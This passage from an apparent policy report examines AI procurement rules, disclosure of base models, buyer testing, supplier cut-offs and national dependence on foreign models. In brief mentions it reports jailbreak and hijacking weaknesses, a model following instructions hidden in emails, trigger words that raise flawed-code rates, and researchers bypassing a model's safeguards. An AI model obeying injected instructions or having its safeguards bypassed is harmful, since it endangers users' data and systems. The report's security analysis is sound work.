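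The GSA, which buys for much of the federal government, has gone further. The March draft of its clause banned components "manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities", according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). Industry objected to the draft's breadth, and the GSA dropped the ban in June. The final version requires contractors to maximise their use of systems developed and operated in the United States. They must also disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Contractors would presumably have to disclose that a model was trained to follow Chinese censorship rules, but they would first need to find out about the training.

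The clause also requires contractors to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing a model and to report incidents affecting government data within 72 hours. They have seven days to report a change that increases bias, weakens safeguards or worsens performance, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. The government can run its own automated tests and suspend the model at any time. For now, the clause is a policy that the GSA can rescind, and formal rulemaking is to follow.

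The GSA's clause is less effective when the base model is undisclosed. Contractors must pass its duties on to subcontractors that handle government data. If Cursor runs Kimi's weights on its own servers, Moonshot never sees the data and is not party to any contract that could impose those duties. The contractors' trade group PSC (2026) had called such obligations unworkable for open-weight developers. The GSA's final wording is easier to comply with, but it leaves the seller, in this case Cursor, to find out what Moonshot did.

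The Department of Homeland Security's order on DeepSeek has a similar problem. It bars civilian agencies from buying the company's products and also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted in TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. Agencies can't remove such products unless they know which ones they are. The committees recommended a ban on all Chinese models in federal systems and an AI bill of materials, which would help agencies by listing the models and components inside a product, but neither is law yet.

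Most of the department's reasons concern DeepSeek's own service, which has servers in China and may track users, so they don't apply to an agency that runs the weights on its own machines. The department adds that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, but its example is flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app. China's foreign ministry objected to the "over-generalization of national security". Belgium, Italy and Taiwan have also banned officials from using DeepSeek, according to Cybernews' *US bans DeepSeek AI products from federal agencies*.

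Bidders who answer the British questions disclose that a product contains AI, but they can do so without naming the base model. The European clauses give a buyer much more information, if it has the bargaining power to insist on them. China's registration rule is the clearest about which model an app uses, though a heavily retrained model might be registered under a new name.

### Substitutes for disclosure

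**Trials on the buyer's own tasks.** The buyer collects real tasks that have never been online, decides in advance what counts as success and runs each product on them. With 200 tasks, a success rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a bad product but not to choose between two good ones. Reliably distinguishing 80% from 75% takes about 1,100 tasks per product, or fewer if both products attempt the same ones. The main expense is staff time. If each task takes 15 minutes to prepare and grade, 200 tasks take 50 hours and 1,100 take 275.

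A trial can miss rare failures. If 200 tasks produce no dangerous result, the true rate could still be about 1.5%, or 150 failures in 10,000 jobs. Some failures also depend on wording that the buyer would never think to try. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* measured how often DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in response to ordinary requests, then added politically sensitive words and found more flaws. A smaller version of R1 often showed a stronger effect. CrowdStrike sells security products, but a buyer can copy its method by repeating the same tasks with irrelevant details changed.

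A buyer can use the contract to require the supplier to list its base models, give notice of changes, allow audits and provide a way for the buyer to export its data. These clauses take legal work and probably raise the price, and some suppliers will refuse them. A small firm paying for a few subscriptions usually has to accept the standard terms.

For a buyer who must exclude certain models, the most useful clause is a written promise about which base model the product uses, because neither a trial nor a security certificate would reveal this. But the promise is reliable only if the supplier knows the base model and reports it honestly. Under the GSA clause, the 72 hours for reporting a material violation start only when the contractor actually knows about it. The remedy also may not cover the buyer's losses. If the government ends a contract because of a contractor's failure, the contractor's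 liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of the affected order, or $250,000 on an order of $1 million.

**Certification.** The supplier pays an assessor to check it against a standard, and can then show the result to every customer. The GSA generally requires government data to stay on agreed premises or in services authorised under FedRAMP, the federal security programme for cloud services. Agencies then don't each have to inspect the same data centre, but they have fewer products to choose from. The certificate covers the service's security controls. It doesn't cover which base model the service uses or how the model behaves, so a certified service could still run a model that follows any instruction it finds in an email.

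**Self-hosting open weights.** A bank that runs a model on its own servers keeps its data in-house and decides when to change versions, but it must pay for hardware and people who can maintain it. Even the heavily compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of about ten Nvidia H200 chips before the model processes any input. According to NIST, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on H200s and newer B200s rented in the cloud. A bank that rents chips avoids buying them but must again trust a supplier with its data.

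Self-hosting also makes the buyer responsible for security. CAISI found R1-0528's vulnerabilities to hijacking and jailbreaking by running the weights on machines it controlled, so hosting the model privately would not have removed them. The bank would have to add its own filters, limit what the agent can do and watch for new attacks. It still wouldn't know what was in the training data, or whether some unusual phrase makes the model behave differently.

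## Dependence on foreign models and suppliers

A bank that runs Kimi K3.1 Pro on its own servers doesn't need Moonshot's permission to keep using it. It does need someone to sell it chips, and within a year or so it will probably want a newer model. Reliance on a supplier becomes dependence when the supplier's withdrawal, or a change in its terms, would be costly and hard to replace. How dependent a buyer or a country is comes down to how likely it is to lose access, how much it would lose, and how long a replacement would take. Multiplying the three gives a rough expected cost:

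expected yearly loss = chance of a cut-off in a year × loss per day × days to replace

Suppose a hospital uses a foreign model to write up patient notes. It estimates a 5% chance each year of losing access to the model, extra staff costs of £20,000 for each day without one, and 60 days to approve and install a replacement. The expected loss is £60,000 a year. If the hospital keeps a second model approved and can switch in two days, the expected loss falls to £2,000 a year. The hospital has little influence over the chance of losing access, which depends on foreign companies and governments, but it can do a lot to shorten the time it takes to switch.

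The expected loss understates the supplier's bargaining power. A cut-off would cost the unprepared hospital £1.2 million, so the hospital might accept a steep price rise to avoid even a small chance of being cut off.

A single AI service can rely on several foreign suppliers, and losing each of them has different effects.

| Reliance on | How access can end | What stops at once | What makes replacement slow |
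|---|---|---|---|
| A closed model | The developer or its government withdraws it | Everything that calls the model | Adapting and retesting each use |
| A cloud service | The provider closes the account, or a government demands a licence | Every model that runs there | Moving data and finding spare capacity |
| Chips | A government blocks exports | New purchases; installed chips keep running | Few companies make comparable chips |
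| Updates | The developer retires a version or stops releasing weights | Retired closed models; downloaded weights keep working | Training a successor or changing developer |

### Cut-offs since 2025

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. The order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for all users, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

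Access to Mythos returned in stages. The government approved it for a set of US organisations on 26 June. At the end of the month, Anthropic was still working to extend it to other partners in the US and abroad.

Customers probably lost little, because Fable had been available to them for only three days and the order didn't cover older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. Banning a model that companies had built on for a year would have done far more damage.

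The cause would have been hard to predict. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same ones. Anthropic has an interest in playing down the risk, but if it is right, customers lost access because of a capability that rival models also have. Fable also returned with a stricter filter, which blocks harmless coding requests more often.

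If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, American companies might have kept access for only some of their staff. In its client guide *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality.

OpenAI was not much of an alternative that month, because the government had also asked it to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). In late June, most customers could buy neither Anthropic's newest model nor OpenAI's.

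Suppliers also exclude customers on their own initiative. The Decoder reported that since September 2025, Anthropic has refused to serve companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in countries it doesn't support, such as China. The ban includes their overseas operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). A German engineering firm would therefore lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought 51% of it. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the ban on the grounds that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or help the intelligence services, wherever they operate.

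Cursor also nearly lost access to OpenAI's models because of a change of owner. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI used a clause that let it cancel the contract after a change of control, and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. It gave 76 days' notice, the maximum under the contract, and said it would supply no new models in the meantime. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says the company could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Elon Musk's companies had broken them before.

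OpenAI extended access when the deadline came instead of cutting it off, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement that also brings its Astra models to the editor, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*). The companies have not published the financial terms or the details of the new protections against misuse.

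Cursor was in a strong bargaining position. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reported that its chief executive, Michael Truell, said OpenAI's models served about 5% of user traffic. Anthropic also promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* repeats TechCrunch's guess that OpenAI wanted the revenue from the deal before its stock market listing. A small foreign customer would have had the same contract risk without that bargaining power.

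Customers can most easily predict losing access to a model when its supplier retires it. OpenAI gave six months' notice that it would remove GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 from its programming interface on 11 December 2026. Requests to these models will then return an error, and versions that customers have fine-tuned on their own data will also stop working, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). A firm that sends GPT-5 mini a billion tokens a month and gets 200 million back pays $650. The recommended replacement would cost $2,000 for the same use. The firm could instead pay $200 for a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, if it is good enough for the work.

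### China's draft export controls

Users outside China could also lose access to Chinese models. In July 2026, Chinese authorities talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access to the country's most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights and source code of models above certain thresholds.

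China's draft export controls on AI models were open for public comment until 15 November, and two accounts differ on which models they would cover. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the main test would cover models that were trained on "important data" and either have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, adds a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and lists the thresholds as separate from the data test. If Shivam's version is right, the rules would cover more models.

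The draft exempts open-source technology that is already public, and other open-source exports would get streamlined licensing. Running a covered model on servers abroad would count as an export, but offering it to foreigners through a website, an app or a programming interface would not. This could push customers towards using the developer's own service, which is less private. An Indian company might need a licence from Beijing to run a closed Chinese model on servers in India, but it would not need one to send its data to the developer.

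Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting open models keep flowing while making clear that it can stop them. Events since the proposal support her argument. According to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with state television announced on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Moonshot then released the weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro while the consultation was still open.

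Even a strict version of the rules could not recall weights that people have already downloaded, but users would lose access to the next model. A model that starts seven months behind the frontier and is never updated is 19 months behind a year later.

### Who uses whose models

Microsoft estimates that DeepSeek had 56% of the market in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia in the second half of 2025, and that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. The chatbot is free and needs no credit card. Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted it through partnerships with African telecom firms. In several of these countries, American companies restrict their services or foreign technology is hard to get.

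A supplier's market share is a poor measure of how many people would notice a cut-off. If 10% of a country's working-age people use AI and DeepSeek has 15% of that market, about 1.5% of working-age people use DeepSeek. A student in Nairobi who loses a free chatbot can probably open another one the same day, but a student in Havana has fewer choices, mainly because American services are restricted there. Restrictions meant to keep American technology away from a country can therefore increase its dependence on China.

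Many developers who build products also choose Chinese models. Researchers at MIT and Hugging Face found that Chinese open models accounted for about 17% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American ones. On OpenRouter, Xiaomi's MiMo models were processing nearly a fifth of all tokens within a year of their launch, according to Gul.

Price is part of the appeal of Chinese models. NDTV expects cheap models that companies can run themselves to attract those trying to cut their AI bills. The House committees found that Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor use Chinese models, but little public evidence shows how much work American companies have moved to these models or how much they saved. Companies that run the weights themselves face less risk of being cut off.

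### Does convergence end dependence?

Some people conclude that dependence matters less as models become closer in capability. If rival models are nearly as good and buyers can switch between them, no supplier can gain much by threatening to withdraw.

There is some evidence that developers can switch suppliers. Cursor could have lost OpenAI as a supplier with limited disruption, and Xiaomi quickly won a fifth of OpenRouter's traffic, which shows that developers were willing to try a new supplier. But router customers are the easiest to win over, because they can often change models by editing one line of code.

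How well one model can replace another depends on the task. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro came close to GPT-5.5 on science questions but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% at rewriting whole programs. A company that lost GPT-5.5 and moved 100 such jobs to V4 Pro would have 56 failures to fix instead of 22, if its jobs resembled the test. Companies that use agents for difficult work are therefore the most exposed to a cut-off.

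Those companies also find it hardest to switch. An agentic workflow includes prompts, project rules, tools, tests and stored memory, all of which may work only with one model on one platform (Popular AI, 2026, *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*). Cursor's users could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but several of the editor's most convenient features depend on models that Cursor supplies.

Even moving between two OpenAI models takes some work. According to TecAdmin, GPT-5 accepts a "minimal" setting for reasoning effort that some of its replacements don't, and one replacement can use tools only through a different programming interface. These changes are small, but retesting takes longer. If each workflow needs a 50-hour trial, a bank with 20 agent workflows would need 1,000 hours, or about six months of one person's work. A bank that has already prepared its test tasks could retest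 much faster.

The rival also needs enough computing power to take on new customers. NDTV reported that Moonshot paused new subscriptions less than two days after launching Kimi K3 because demand had brought its systems close to capacity. Existing subscribers kept their access. A company that had planned to use K3 as a backup would have had to wait, find another host or, once the weights were released, run the model on its own chips. The shortage would be worse after a large cut-off, when thousands of customers would need a replacement at once.

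Limited disclosure makes it hard to know whether a backup model is independent. Until March 2026, a company could have chosen Cursor's Composer 2 as its alternative to Kimi K2.5 without knowing that one was built on the other. Two models with similar scores can also differ in ways that buyers discover only after switching, such as how easily an attacker can hijack them.

The convergence argument therefore holds fairly well for chatbots and routine tasks, but poorly for difficult agentic work. It also applies more to companies' leverage than to governments'. Competition between Anthropic and OpenAI limits what either can charge a French customer. But the US government restricted both companies' newest models in the same month, so a backup from another American supplier does not protect against such restrictions.

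### National responses

Governments have tried to reduce dependence by building a domestic model, adapting foreign open weights, buying from several suppliers or pooling resources with allies.

South Korea chose to develop its own models. In August 2025 its science ministry selected five teams for the work, with 530 billion won (about $390 million) in support and a target of 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. It eliminated two of the teams, Naver Cloud and NC AI, in January 2026. The programme gives Korea people who know how to train large models, which would help it replace a foreign model sooner. But the target looks distant, since no Korean open-weight model that Artificial Analysis had tested by November 2026 could have scored even half as high as Claude Fable 5.2.

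Singapore has spent far less by building on foreign models' weights. Its S$70 million language model programme, announced in December 2023, supports SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Earlier versions included models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 the national programme AI Singapore released a version built on Alibaba's Qwen, and reported that it ranked first among open models with under 200 billion parameters on a benchmark of the region's languages. A small country can get a useful model this way without paying for pretraining, and Singapore has shown it can switch foreign suppliers between versions.

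The best-known example of buying from several suppliers gives some idea of how long replacing one takes, although it is American and involves no foreign dependence. In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In February 2026, after a dispute over military uses of Claude, the government ordered the department to stop using it and allowed up to six months for the change. The department expected to need months even though it had three other suppliers under contract. Anthropic challenged the order in court.

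The European Union has pooled resources in OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in February 2025 with 20 companies, universities and computing centres and a budget of €37.4 million. It aims to produce open models for all the EU's official languages, and its early releases were small reference models for researchers. The budget is a little over a quarter of the $150 million chip deal that Moonshot reportedly dropped in Indonesia, so the project can't replace a frontier supplier. Members share the cost, but each depends on the others to keep paying.

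Sagar Vishnoi of the Indian policy group Future Shift Labs told NDTV that countries like India should build domestic AI capabilities, trusted ways to evaluate models, and computing power instead of trying to replicate frontier models. Evaluation is probably the cheapest of these, and it would shorten the time needed to approve a replacement model from any country.

### Foreign weights and foreign chips

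Building a domestic model may only shift a country's dependence from one foreign supplier to another. Naver's entry in the Korean programme used an image-processing component from Alibaba's Qwen, and the ministry ruled that the entry did not meet the requirement for independent development. SEA-LION's Qwen version is built on Alibaba's model, and a successor built the same way would depend on what Alibaba, and perhaps Beijing, chose to release.

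Chips are harder to replace than model weights. Most national programmes train on Nvidia chips, and suppliers now need an American licence to ship advanced chips to some countries, including Singapore. A Singaporean model could therefore depend on China for its next base model and on the United States for its hardware. Meituan's LongCat shows that Chinese chips can be an alternative, but any other country that used them would still depend on a foreign supplier.

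As the objection says, a country that runs downloaded weights still depends on others for base models and chips, but this dependence is usually less dangerous. A closed American model can stop working within hours, as Fable did. Downloaded weights on chips the country already owns keep running after a ban, and the loss grows over months as the model becomes outdated and the hardware wears out. That gives the country time to find another base model or supplier, provided it has kept people who can adapt and test a new model.
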